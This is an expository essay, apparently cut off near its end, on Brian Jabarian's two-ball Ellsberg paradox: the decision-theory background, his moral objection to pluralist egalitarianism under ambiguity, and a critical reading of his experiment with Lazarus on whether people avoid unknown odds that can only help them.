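# Brian Jabarian on ambiguity aversion and decisions about the far future

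## Unknown probabilities and Jabarian's work on them

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known odds over similar options with unknown odds. People generally show it, and economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether it is a mistake. Brian Jabarian, an economist and philosopher now at the University of Chicago's business school, joined the argument in 2019 with a thought experiment about drawing two balls from an urn. He and the economist Simon Lazarus later tested it on 708 Americans. Jabarian's first interest in the question was partly moral and concerned choices one person makes for another, such as a doctor's choice between a familiar treatment and a new one.

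Economists use "risk" when the possible outcomes have known probabilities, and "ambiguity" when nobody can give them precise probabilities. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) point out in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* that most real decisions involve ambiguity; their examples include estimates of the damage done by carbon emissions and of the value of preventing a death. Philosophers often write "uncertainty" where economists write "ambiguity", and distinguish degrees of it. In *The Morality & Rationality of Ambiguity Aversion*, Jabarian (2019) follows a scale on which uncertainty is moderate if the decision-maker has a reasonable range of probabilities, severe if the range is extreme, and maximal if the decision-maker has no probabilities.

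### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). A player chooses one of two urns and wins $100 for drawing a ball of a named colour. The risky urn, R, holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones. The ambiguous urn, A, also holds 100 balls, each either red or blue, but the player does not know how many there are of each. (Jabarian and Lazarus use blue balls in place of Ellsberg's black ones.) Most people choose R when asked to bet on red, and choose it again when asked to bet on blue.

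Each choice looks sensible alone. Together they fit no probability that the player could assign to the ambiguous urn. Suppose the player thinks that A offers a 40% chance of red. Then R is the better urn for a bet on red, at 50% against 40%. But the same belief gives blue a 60% chance in A, so the player ought to take A for the bet on blue. If the player puts red at 60%, the problem moves to the other bet. At exactly 50% the urns are equally good and there is no reason to prefer R for either colour. In general, let p be the probability of drawing red from A:

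- preferring R for the bet on red requires p < 0.5;
- preferring R for the bet on blue requires 1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 0.5.

No number satisfies both. The player's attitude to money doesn't matter, because each bet pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing should want the larger chance of it.

This was a problem for the leading theory of the time. Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as though they had given every event a single probability and then maximised expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities. Savage meant the axioms as advice for a rational person, so occasional mistakes in people's behaviour would have been only weak evidence against the theory. But Ellsberg claimed that the choices are deliberate and orderly, and that no probabilities, even rough ones,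 explain them. He had put the bets to economists and statisticians at seminars. Some never broke the axioms, and some broke them and felt guilty about it. Others, including Savage, considered the conflict and kept their preferences.

There is a quick argument that they should have changed their minds. A player who is free to pick the colour can toss a fair coin to choose it. The chance of winning from A is then ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever the urn contains, so A becomes an even bet, just like R. An ambiguity-averse player can reply that once the coin has landed, they again hold a bet on one particular colour from an urn of unknown contents, which is what they disliked. Whether this reply is good enough depends on whether one should judge the plan before the toss or the bet after it, and decision theorists disagree about that.

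Ellsberg did not see his finding as specifically about aversion. A minority of people preferred the unknown urn both times, which violates Savage's axioms just as badly, and he considered them no less reasonable than the majority. The later philosophical debate is usually about whether ambiguity aversion is rationally permissible, rather than required. According to Jabarian, some leading decision theorists claim only that it is permissible, and even that remains in dispute.

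### Two rules for a set of probabilities

If no single probability fits, one can work with all the probabilities that the player considers possible. Call this set P. For a bet f and any probability p in P, write E_p(f) for the bet's expected value when p is the true probability. The maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989, ranks bets by their lowest expected value:

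V(f) = min E_p(f), taken over all p in P.

The Hurwicz rule, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the lowest and the highest:

V(f) = α · min E_p(f) + (1 − α) · max E_p(f), with α between 0 and 1.

The weight α expresses caution. At α = 1 the Hurwicz rule is the maxmin rule.

If a player thinks the chance of drawing red from urn A could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, the expected value of the $100 bet on red is between $25 and $75. Under the maxmin rule, the bet is worth $25. Under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.7, it is worth 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 75 = $40. The same bet on urn R is worth $50 under either rule, because the probability is known and the lowest and highest expected values are therefore the same, so the player chooses R.

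For the bet on blue from A, the range is again $25 to $75, and the player still chooses R. These choices fit Ellsberg's pattern, and under this rule they involve no contradiction. The bet on red does worst when p is 0.25 and the bet on blue does worst when p is 0.75, so the player can be pessimistic about both colours without believing that both are unlikely. The rule also covers the minority who don't prefer R. With α at 0.5, the bet from A is worth $50 and the player is indifferent. With α at 0.2, it is worth $65 and the player prefers A.

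A lot depends on which probabilities P includes, and the formulas don't specify this. Urn A, as described, could contain 100 blue balls or 100 red ones. If P therefore includes every probability from 0 to 1, the bet on red and the bet on blue each have a maxmin value of zero. Someone who follows the maxmin rule would then refuse to pay a cent for either bet, although one of the two is certain to win $100. That seems too cautious for an urn, but it is less clear whether it is too cautious for an untested drug that could, at worst, blind a patient.

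Neither rule penalizes ambiguity itself. A bet from A loses value only because some probability in P gives it a low expected value. If an ambiguous bet had an expected value of at least $50 on every probability in P, its lowest value would be at least $50, and so would any weighted average of its lowest and highest values. A player following either rule would therefore never strictly prefer the $50 bet from R. Jabarian's two-ball gamble is such a bet, since its odds are unknown but never worse than even.

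### Longtermism and cluelessness

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or matter most, in deciding what to do now. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have defended the stronger version. Nobody has a record of how often a given kind of policy turns out well after a thousand years, so longtermists must often choose under ambiguity.

Cluelessness is being unable to say whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of its alternative. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* gives the example of charities that pay for schools and clinics in a poor country, which may let a despotic government spend more of its own money on its army. The act has a higher expected value than its alternative on some probabilities in the set P and a lower one on others.

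Mogensen and Thorstad, in *Tough enough?*, use the word more loosely, as another name for severe uncertainty about the long-run effects of policy. The narrower sense is more useful for Jabarian's work because someone can face ambiguity without being clueless about which option has the higher expected value. This happens when an option has unknown odds but is better than its alternative on every probability in P.

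### The papers

Jabarian studied philosophy and economics at Aix-Marseille and philosophy of science at the London School of Economics, then completed two doctorates in 2023, according to *Brian Jabarian*, a Chicago Booth staff profile. The first, in July, was in economics at the Paris School of Economics. *The Economics of Moral Uncertainty* (Jabarian, 2023) opens with a chapter on the two-ball experiment, followed by a study of how the format of social media posts affects critical thinking and a climate-economy model that allows for uncertainty about inequality.

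Jabarian's philosophy doctorate followed in September, at Panthéon-Sorbonne. In his thesis, *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale*, Jabarian (2023) asks what people should do when they are unsure what they should do. This problem differs from ambiguity, because a doctor may know the exact odds of every treatment and still be unsure whether fairness between patients should count for more than the total benefit. However, Jabarian counts the article on the two-ball thought experiment among those that grew out of the second half of the thesis.

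The thought experiment began as a contribution to a discussion on the philosophy blog PEA Soup on 15 and 16 May 2019. The discussion was about "Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty", an article by the philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve that treats exposure to ambiguity as bad for the people exposed. Virginia Tech's *Thomas Rowe Discusses Egalitarianism and Uncertainty* (2019) announced the event and named Jabarian as the author of the critical précis, the summary with objections that opens such a discussion.

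The piece has appeared under several titles. In the philosophy thesis, Jabarian calls the blog version "The Moral Costs of Ambiguity Aversion". The revised text of April 2020, on the preprint server arXiv, is titled *The Morality & Rationality of Ambiguity Aversion*. Jabarian's personal website lists a 2020 paper called *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*. The paper on the 2022 experiment cites "Jabarian (2019)" as the source of the idea, and the arXiv text dates its first version to 15 May 2019, the day the blog discussion opened.

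Jabarian and Lazarus put the experiment online in June 2022. By November it was Jabarian's job market paper, the paper a new economist sends out with job applications. Its main finding was that 55% of subjects preferred known odds even where the unknown odds could only be better. In 2023 CESifo, a research network in Munich, reissued it as a working paper under the shorter title *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*. Jabarian's later work is mostly about artificial intelligence in firms and hiring. It includes a study with Pëllumb Reshidi of job applicants who may choose between a human interviewer and an AI one, which is the subject of Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*.

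### Ties to longtermist institutions

Longtermist institutions supported Jabarian during this work. In the acknowledgements of the philosophy thesis, Jabarian mentions research visits to Jerusalem, New York, Australia and the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied how to do the most good and closed in July 2025. Jabarian also thanks MacAskill and the Forethought Foundation, a funder of research on global priorities, for intellectual and financial support. The acknowledgements of the two-ball experiment list the foundation as one of several funders of Jabarian's research stay at Princeton.

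Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists Jabarian among the 2019 fellows returning for 2020. It places his research in behavioural economics and political economy, and describes his work on how to design institutions that reflect the way people actually behave. The description doesn't mention the two-ball argument, ambiguity or the far future. Other entries on the page are more directly relevant. The one for the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, whom Jabarian thanks in the 2020 text for useful discussions, includes the question of whether longtermism still holds if we are clueless about almost all the effects of our actions.

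Besides holding fellowships, Jabarian announced a project in May 2022 to build a community of economists within effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible (Jabarian, 2022, *Introducing EAecon*). On 7 February 2023, Jabarian presented the two-ball experiment online in the Oxford institute's seminar series. The announcement, Global Priorities Institute's *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023), uses the paper's abstract, with nothing added about future generations or charitable priorities.

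That talk did not lead to a publication with the Global Priorities Institute. The institute's final publication list, which covers its staff, its affiliates and the outside authors in its working paper series, includes no paper by Jabarian. The philosopher Lara Buchak wrote the institute's working paper on ambiguity and giving, *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, which the journal *Utilitas* published in 2023.

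## Is it wrong to expose others to unknown odds?

Rowe and Voorhoeve's *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (2018) opens with the UK government preparing for a new strain of H1N1 flu in the spring of 2009. The government could spend £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget, on antiviral drugs and a new vaccine for the whole population, or much less on a limited stock. The abstract, reprinted in Virginia Tech's *Thomas Rowe Publishes in Philosophy & Public Affairs* (2018), gives new medical treatments and climate policy as other examples of ambiguity. Many people would pay something to avoid ambiguity, and Rowe and Voorhoeve think this is permissible. Their theory is about what follows when the consequences fall on somebody else.

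### The theory, with two patients

Rowe and Voorhoeve call their theory pluralist egalitarianism under uncertainty. It aims to improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality both in people's prospects and in how their lives turn out. A person's prospect consists of the outcomes they might get and whatever anyone knows about the odds.

In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, Jabarian (2019) applies the theory to two patients, Ann and Bea, who are strangers to each other and to the doctor. Without treatment, both will go blind and have a lifetime well-being of 50. A full cure would raise this to 80. The doctor cannot afford to cure both for certain.

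When the odds are known, the recommendations are as follows:

- Giving each patient an equal chance of being the one cured is better than simply curing Ann, because Bea gets a chance too.
- A treatment that cures both or neither, at 50% each, is better still. Each patient's expected well-being is 65 either way, but now neither ends up worse off than the other.
- A partial cure that gives each patient 65 for certain is exactly as good as the both-or-neither treatment. If the partial cure gives them any less than 65, the doctor should take the gamble.

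Now suppose that the both-or-neither treatment is new and nobody knows its odds. Rowe and Voorhoeve value such prospects with the Hurwicz rule. If the chance of a cure could be anything from 0 to 1, and α is 0.6, each patient's prospect is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62. That is three points less than under the familiar treatment, and the difference is the "burden" of uncertainty. A doctor with this α should prefer a certain 63 for each patient to the new treatment, but not to the familiar one.

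The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose Ann gets a new treatment with unknown odds and Bea gets one that works half the time. At α = 0.6, Ann's prospect is worth 62 and Bea's is worth 65. If instead each gets a treatment whose chance of success lies between 25% and 75%, each prospect is worth 63.5. The total is 127 in both cases, but the second option is better according to the theory because the patients share the burden equally.

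A doctor who has no evidence for one particular probability doesn't have to make one up. Each treatment then has a range of expected values, and it seems reasonable to be cautious and give the low end more weight, which is why ambiguity can count as a burden. Rowe and Voorhoeve claim only that this caution is permissible. On their view, a doctor who gives both ends the same weight (α = 0.5) makes no mistake. Jabarian notes that they also assume the caution is rationally permissible, without arguing for it.

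Even this modest assumption can lead a utilitarian to violate the Pareto principle for prospects, which requires choosing an option that improves everyone's prospects. If a treatment will cure exactly one of the two patients, and there is no information about which, each patient's prospect is worth 62 at α = 0.6. Both would therefore have better prospects with a certain 64. But the treatment produces a total well-being of 130 whatever happens, against 128 for the certain option, so a utilitarian who cares only about the total would choose the treatment. Voorhoeve argues in *Egalitarianism under Ambiguity* that ambiguity aversion brings views ranging from egalitarianism to utilitarianism into conflict with the principle. Utilitarians have used the principle to argue against egalitarians, and they can hardly keep doing so if their own view violates it.

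### Two doses that must match

Jabarian's objection starts from a treatment that takes two doses. The doctor can give Ann a familiar medicine, which works half the time, or a new one that nobody has tried on her illness, and may use the same medicine for both doses. Jabarian treats a dose of the familiar medicine as a draw from the risky urn and a dose of the new one as a draw from the ambiguous urn. The treatment cures Ann if the two balls have the same colour. In the first version of the case, the doctor has to choose both doses in advance.

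The argument has three premises:

1. The doctor should do what is best for Ann.
2. Two draws from the ambiguous urn (AA) give her at least as good a chance of a cure as two draws from the risky urn (RR), and usually a better one.
3. Pluralist egalitarianism requires the doctor to reject AA because its odds are unknown.

If all three are true, the theory recommends the wrong treatment.

The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of red balls in the ambiguous urn. The doctor puts the first ball back before drawing again, so the chance of two reds is p² and the chance of two of the other colour is (1 − p)². The chance of a match is therefore

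p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

The squared term is never negative, so the chance of a match is never below ½, and it equals ½ only if the urn is evenly split. If a third of the balls are red, the chance is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. If all the balls are the same colour, a match is certain. RR always has a chance of exactly ½.

The medicine is odd, though, because if a red ball stands for a dose that works, two doses that fail will also cure Ann. It would be more natural to assume that both doses have to work. The new medicine would then cure her with probability p², against ¼ for the familiar one. At p = 0.3 that is 9% against 25%, so the doctor has an ordinary reason to be careful. The argument also depends on using the same new medicine twice. With two different untested medicines, one with a 90% chance of "red" and the other with a 10% chance, the doses would match only 18% of the time. So we can't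 learn much about typical new treatments from the example. It can still be a counterexample to a moral theory, since a theory that recommends RR here would be wrong about at least one possible case.

The third premise is the weak one, because the Hurwicz rule never ranks a gamble like AA below RR. Suppose, as before, that blindness is worth 50 and a cure 80. RR is then worth 65. AA is worth at least 65, when the urn is evenly split, and at most 80. At α = 0.6 its value is 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 80 = 71, so an ambiguity-averse doctor should prefer AA. Only a doctor with the most extreme aversion, α = 1, would be indifferent.

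Jabarian's payoffs make the result even clearer. In the two-ball case, a cure through AA gives Ann a well-being of 80, compared with 50 for a cure through RR. If the treatment fails, she has a miserable life, to which Jabarian assigns no number. AA's lowest expected value is 15 points above the value of RR, so even the doctor with α = 1 should choose AA.

Jabarian reaches the opposite conclusion because he states the theory's core principle as a rule that one should choose the risky prospect whenever the alternative is an uncertain one. A doctor who followed that rule would reject AA. Rowe and Voorhoeve don't use that rule. They value each prospect with the Hurwicz formula, and their examples compare treatments that are alike except that the odds of one are unknown. AA and RR differ in more than this, because AA's unknown odds are at least as good as RR's known ones. Jabarian thanks both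 philosophers for written comments on the paper, but does not report an answer from them on this point.

On another reading of the theory, ambiguity counts against an option because not knowing the odds is unpleasant for Ann. Jabarian sometimes suggests this by describing the drawback as the experience of uncertainty itself. Suppose the anxiety makes her five points worse off. If the urn is close to evenly split, AA could be worse for her than RR at equal payoffs. But then avoiding AA need not be a mistake, because Ann really would suffer anxiety in exchange for the small improvement in her chances. The objection needs ambiguity to count against AA enough to rule it out without making Ann worse off, and neither reading provides that.

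### Choosing one dose at a time

The objection does better in its second version, where the doctor sees the result of the first dose before choosing the second. Jabarian built it on an unpublished thought experiment by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, which compared RR with the two mixed sequences. Jabarian added AA. The payoffs also differ between sequences:

| Sequence | Chance of a match, before the first draw | Ann's well-being if cured |
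|---|---|---|
| Risky, then risky (RR) | 0.5 | 50 |
| Ambiguous, then risky (AR) | 0.5 | 60 |
| Risky, then ambiguous (RA) | 0.5 | 80 |
| Ambiguous, then ambiguous (AA) | 0.5 to 1 | 80 |

The mixed sequences have exactly a one-half chance of success because the ball from the risky urn is equally likely to match either colour, just as a coin toss is equally likely to pick either colour. However, RA looks like an even bet only before the first draw. Once the doctor has drawn a red ball from the risky urn, the treatment works only if the ambiguous urn also yields red, and the odds of that are unknown.

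Jabarian's naive doctor thinks only about the next draw and dislikes unknown odds, so the doctor draws from the risky urn both times. This sequence, RR, gives Ann an even chance of a life at 50, while AR would have given her the same chance of a life at 60. The doctor has given up 10 points of Ann's well-being for nothing, and 30 points compared with AA.

A foresighted doctor does a little better. This doctor knows that if they draw from the risky urn first, they will then refuse to draw from the ambiguous one and end up with RR. So they start with the ambiguous urn and finish with the risky one. Ann gets AR and, if cured, loses 20 points compared with RA or AA. Jabarian adds that this doctor violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option you don't choose should not affect your choice among the others. The doctor would prefer RA to AR if starting with the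 risky urn meant having to finish with the ambiguous one. Allowing RR as well makes them switch to AR, although they never choose RR.

Whether this happens depends on how cautious the doctor is. If a failed treatment is worth 0, then after a first ball from the risky urn, a second risky draw is worth 25. An ambiguous draw is worth between 0 and 80, which the Hurwicz rule values at 80 × (1 − α), so the doctor refuses the ambiguous draw only if α is above about 0.69. After a first ball from the ambiguous urn, the doctor knows that the urn holds at least one ball of that colour, so the chance of a match is between 1% and 100%. At α = 0.6, a second ambiguous draw is then worth about 32.5, compared with 30 for a risky one. A foresighted doctor with α = 0.6 therefore gives Ann the new medicine twice, and she loses nothing.

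Jabarian's payoffs make the sequential argument weaker, since they reward the doctor for continuing with the new medicine. If a cure were worth 80 in every sequence, the risky second draw would be worth 40, and a doctor with α = 0.6 would abandon AA after the first dose. So would a doctor with almost any α above one half. Ann's chance of a cure would then be 0.5 instead of something between 0.5 and 1, even though the doctor could see beforehand that AA was the better plan. These results assume that the doctor still takes seriously every mix of balls that the first draw has not ruled out. A doctor who discounted the mixes that made the first result very unlikely would be more willing to continue.

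### Is it irrational to abandon the plan?

This kind of reversal is an old problem for ambiguity aversion. In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, then so is behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as turning down free information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. Jabarian cites their article as the origin of the framework that Fleurbaey used.

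One of their examples uses an urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A player who follows the maxmin rule would rather bet on "red or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls, than on "black or yellow", which could cover as few as 30. Suppose the player can first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, they win either way. If it isn't, they choose between black and red. The chance of black is then at least one third, while the chance of red could be zero, so the player picks black. This amounts to betting on "black or yellow", the bet they originally liked less. A player who foresees this will refuse the information.

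The economist Marciano Siniscalchi replied to them in the same year. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, lists three things one might want from a theory of choice over time:

- it allows any attitude to ambiguity;
- it judges each later choice only by what can still happen;
- it has people carry out the plans they made.

No theory can fully provide all three. Savage's theory provides the last two by ruling out Ellsberg's preferences, and people who have those preferences must give up something else.

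Siniscalchi agrees that naive choice is irrational, because it can lead to an option that is worse in every case, so nobody in this debate is defending Jabarian's naive doctor. But Siniscalchi does defend the foresighted chooser. The player refuses information in order to keep to their original bet, much as a smoker might flush away a packet of cigarettes, and not because they are averse to information itself. If the player could commit to a plan beforehand, extra information would never make them worse off.

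Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison with smoking. A craving has a physical cause, they said, but people can drop a way of thinking about unknown odds when they find that it works badly. Siniscalchi answers that we should discuss only preferences that people still hold after thinking them over. If someone has reflected and is content to be inconsistent over time, calling them irrational just expresses the critic's own taste for consistency.

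Other theorists give up the second item on the list instead and let later choices depend on the earlier plan. A doctor who had planned AA would then go through with it. Siniscalchi has doubts about this approach, since two people with the same information could see different amounts of ambiguity in the same bet just because they had faced different choices earlier.

I find Siniscalchi's defence more convincing for people who bet with their own money than for doctors.

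The player's inconsistency in the urn example harms the player, but when the doctor abandons AA, it harms Ann. The doctor's feelings about unknown odds are a poor justification for lowering her chance of a cure. The sequential case does support committing in advance, so a doctor who expects to abandon AA after the first dose should prescribe both doses at the start, if they can. That turns the second version of the case back into the first, where the Hurwicz rule favours AA.

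### Whose caution should count?

If the doctor knows that Ann is willing to take RA, with its chance of a life at 80, Jabarian sees no reasonable justification for overruling her and imposing a more cautious choice that would deny her the better life. This last objection doesn't depend on the arithmetic of matching balls. It applies equally to public policy, where planners should take their attitude to uncertainty from the citizens unless they have a better source of information. Citizens might also be averse to ambiguity in some public decisions and drawn to it in others, so a single level of caution for every policy could misrepresent them.

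Rowe and Voorhoeve can accept much of this. They hold that ambiguity aversion is permissible, so a doctor may use Ann's α instead of the doctor's own. The objection applies to a doctor or planner who treats their own caution as a moral requirement. It would apply equally to one who was neutral about ambiguity and imposed that neutrality on a cautious patient.

The choice is harder when people disagree and must share one treatment. Suppose Ann and Bea must both get either the familiar both-or-neither treatment, worth 65 to each, or the new one with unknown odds. If Ann's α is 0.3 and Bea's is 0.7, the new treatment is worth 71 to Ann and 59 to Bea. Either choice goes against one of them, and averaging their attitudes doesn't settle the matter, because it values the new treatment at exactly 65 too. Planners often don't know people's attitudes. A defender of the theory could suggest a modest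 degree of caution as a compromise, but Jabarian leaves open whether planners in that position should prefer a less uncertain option with lower expected payoffs.

AA at equal payoffs is different, because a patient doesn't have to like ambiguity to prefer it to RR. If Ann asks for RR, she may not have noticed that AA cannot give her a worse chance, and a doctor who explains the arithmetic gives her information without imposing an attitude. If she understands the explanation and still asks for RR, the doctor has to decide whether to respect a choice that can lower her chance of a cure but cannot raise it.

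## Do people avoid unknown odds even when these can only help?

Many people seem to share Ann's preference for RR. Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the US population in age and gender. Each gamble paid $3 for a win and nothing for a loss. Subjects saw one gamble at a time beside a list of sure payments from $0 to $3, in 10-cent steps, and marked the point at which they would rather have the money. This gave their certainty equivalent, the sure payment they valued as much as the gamble.

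At the end, the computer randomly picked three gambles and one line from each list, and subjects got whatever they had preferred on those lines. Subjects valued most gambles twice, with slightly different numbers of balls, so that the experimenters could correct for careless answers. Jabarian and Lazarus dropped 172 people who failed a quiz or an attention check, or whose two answers about one gamble differed by more than $1, which left 708. The average gap between RR and AA was 8.6 cents among the 708 and 8.4 cents among all 880, so the exclusions hardly affected the result.

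Everyone valued RR, AA and Ellsberg's two one-ball bets, R and A, in which the player names a colour. Each subject also took part in one of four treatments:

- "nudging" (179 people), with limits on what the ambiguous urn could contain;
- "complexity" (158), with an urn filled by a known lottery;
- "robustness" (192), with two separate ambiguous urns, and some three-ball gambles;
- "order" (179), with one ball from each urn.

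### Where the 55% comes from

On average, subjects valued R at 118.13 cents and AA at 101.03 cents, and 54.9% valued R more highly (the 55% in the paper's abstract). But R has known odds and is also simpler than AA, because it involves only one ball. RR has known odds and involves as many balls as AA. When AA is compared with RR instead, the share who valued the bet with known odds more highly falls to 44.6%, and the average gap falls from 17.1 cents to 8.6, about half. The other half is the gap between R and RR, which both win exactly half the time and involve no ambiguity.

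In the 2023 version, Jabarian and Lazarus explain that they used R because experimenters usually measure an aversion against a simple even bet, so they can compare the two-ball result with ordinary ambiguity aversion (R minus A) and with earlier work. They also point out that both gaps are statistically significant and contradict the same theories. But the choice of R doubles the apparent size of the effect. It has also caused confusion, as in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, where Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) report that 55% of subjects bet on the risky urn in the two-ball gamble, when the figure for that comparison is 44.6%.

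Both percentages count anyone whose valuations differed by as little as 5 cents, and the paper doesn't report how many of the other 55.4% valued AA above RR and how many were indifferent. The average gap, 8.6 cents, is better evidence and is too large to be chance (t = 7.4).

### Did the subjects understand?

The obvious explanation is that people don't realise an uneven urn helps them. The nudging treatment was meant to test this. Subjects valued two-ball gambles on three urns of 100 balls, knowing only the range in which the number of red balls lay:

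- 40 to 60 red, which wins 50% to 52% of the time: 98.6 cents;
- 60 to 100 red, which wins at least 52% of the time: 132.2 cents;
- 95 to 100 red, which wins at least 90.5% of the time: 207.7 cents.

Of the 179 subjects, 147 ranked the urns correctly, allowing for ties. Yet people in this treatment preferred R to AA just as strongly as everyone else. Their average gap between the two was 1.1 cents larger, and a test for a smaller gap gave p = .63. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that subjects understood the gamble well enough and were avoiding ambiguity for its own sake.

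The test is weaker than it looks because only half of the 179 people saw the three urns before they valued AA. The rest saw them afterwards, too late to affect their valuations, but the comparison counts them as treated. For the whole group, the reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from a 5.5-cent reduction in the gap to a 7.7-cent increase. If seeing the urns had no effect on those who saw them afterwards, it could have reduced the gap by up to 11 cents among those who saw them first, which is almost two-thirds of the 17-cent gap.

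Subjects could also rank these urns correctly without seeing why AA is a good bet. It is easy to see that two reds are likely when an urn has at least 60 red balls. With AA, subjects have to notice that a surplus of either colour helps, even though nobody knows which colour is in surplus.

### A gamble with known odds that people also disliked

The complexity treatment gives a stronger reason for doubt. Here the computer filled an urn, C, by a lottery that the experimenters explained: every number of red balls from 0 to 100 was equally likely. In gamble CC, the player draws twice from this urn and wins if the colours match. For a given share p of red balls, the chance of a match is ½ + 2(p − ½)², as with AA. But since the player knows how likely each p is, they can work out the overall chance. The average of (p − ½)² over the 101 possible urns is 0.085, so

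chance of winning CC = ½ + 2 × 0.085 = 0.67.

CC is therefore an unambiguous 67% chance of $3, with an expected payment of $2.01, against $1.50 for R. Subjects nevertheless valued CC at about 103.8 cents, about 13 cents less than R. The gap for AA was 17 cents, which is not statistically significantly different (t = 1.05). Jabarian and Lazarus describe CC as a 50-50 gamble, so they don't discuss why people gave up better odds that they could have calculated.

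The next table compares the main gambles. Only subjects in the relevant treatments valued C, CC and RRR. RRR pays if three balls from the risky urn all match.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Average value in cents |
|---|---|---|
| R: one ball, risky urn | 50% | 118.1 |
| C: one ball, lottery urn | 50% | 110.1 |
| RR: two balls, risky urn | 50% | 109.6 |
| A: one ball, ambiguous urn | unknown, 0 to 100% | 105.8 |
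| CC: two balls, lottery urn | 67% | 103.8 |
| AA: two balls, ambiguous urn | unknown, 50 to 100% | 101.0 |
| RRR: three balls, risky urn | 25% | 97.7 |

These values have little to do with the chance of winning. Subjects valued RRR at 98 cents, although its expected payment is 75 cents, and valued R well below its expected payment of 150 cents. The same people are unlikely to have worked out AA's odds and still chosen to avoid it. A simpler explanation is that they valued a gamble less for each feature that made it harder to think about, such as a second ball or an urn with uncertain contents.

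The correlations are consistent with this. After correcting for careless answers, the gap between R and AA correlates at 0.95 with the gap between R and RR, and at 0.89 with ordinary ambiguity aversion. Part of each correlation arises automatically, because every gap includes the person's value for R. Still, dislike of AA correlates at least as strongly with dislike of a second ball as with dislike of unknown odds.

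Jabarian and Lazarus accept that ambiguity and complexity are hard to separate. They argue that ambiguity would still affect behaviour even if it did so by making a gamble more complex. That may be right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that people dislike ambiguity for its own sake. The average values of CC and AA differ by less than 3 cents, which leaves little for ambiguity itself to explain.

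### One urn or two?

Subjects may also have misunderstood the rules and treated the two draws as coming from separate urns. AA could then win less than half the time, because the two urns could contain different mixes of balls.

The robustness treatment included a gamble of this kind, with one ball from each of two ambiguous urns that the computer had filled independently. Subjects who understood the difference should have valued AA more than this gamble. On average, subjects valued AA only 1.7 cents more, which could easily be chance (t = 0.60), so the experiment cannot rule out the misunderstanding. The instructions may have encouraged it, since the experimenters told subjects that the contents of urn A would change from one question to the next.

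Jabarian and Lazarus reply that this belief could not explain the result by itself. If the same procedure fills the urn before each draw, and m is the average share of red balls it produces, the chance of a match is m² + (1 − m)², which is at least one half. However, this reply works only for someone who assumes a common procedure. Someone who just thinks of two urns with unknown contents can imagine that one holds all red balls and the other all blue, and so has an ordinary reason for caution.

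They did find evidence against a more suspicious belief, that the experimenters would refill the urn to make the player lose. Subjects who believed this would value RA, which draws from the ambiguous urn second, less than AR, which draws from it first. In the order treatment, subjects valued the two about equally, at 95 and 97 cents. But both gambles have exactly even odds, like RR, and subjects valued them about 11 cents less. Either subjects disliked any gamble involving the ambiguous urn, or they didn't see that the risky ball makes the odds even.

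Jabarian and Lazarus propose a follow-up that would change one detail of the nudging treatment. Subjects would learn that at least 95 of the 100 balls have the same colour, but not which colour. Two draws from one such urn match at least 90.5% of the time. Anyone who imagines two separate urns would put the chance of a match close to 50%, because one urn might be nearly all red and the other nearly all blue. If people valued this gamble far above AA, that would be strong evidence against the separate-urns explanation.

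A second proposal in their appendix, which seems more important, is a one-ball bet on red, drawn from either the risky urn or an ambiguous urn with at least 50 red balls out of 100. Jabarian and Lazarus expect most people to choose the ambiguous urn. They suggest that people may think in probabilities only when a question almost forces them to, as this one does. If so, the two-ball result would depend on people failing to notice that AA's odds are better, because a dislike of ambiguity strong enough to outweigh better odds should make people avoid the ambiguous urn in the one-ball bet too.

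### Which theories does the result contradict?

If subjects did believe that both balls came from one urn with fixed contents and that the first draw had no effect on the second, then a strict preference for RR over AA contradicts the maxmin and Hurwicz rules, expected utility theory, and every other theory that includes monotonicity. Monotonicity forbids choosing one option over another that is better whatever the facts turn out to be. Kuzmics and colleagues say that most of the well-known models of ambiguity aversion include this requirement, though they name a few that lack it.

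Savage's theory by itself even allows a person to be certain that two draws from the ambiguous urn always have opposite colours, and that person would be right to refuse AA. In an appendix to the 2023 version, Jabarian and Lazarus therefore add two conditions. The person must be equally willing to bet on either colour from the risky urn, and must treat draws from the ambiguous urn as independent, with the same odds each time, once its contents are fixed. They prove that anyone who meets both conditions considers AA at least as likely to win as R. Someone who imagines separate urns breaks the second condition, so their choices refute none of these theories.

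### Other experiments on ambiguity

The link with complexity is older than the two-ball experiment. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) found that people's attitudes to ambiguity were closely tied to their attitudes to compound lotteries, which are lotteries whose outcomes are other lotteries, like urn C. The subjects who treated a compound lottery as equal to a simple one with the same overall odds were also neutral about ambiguity.

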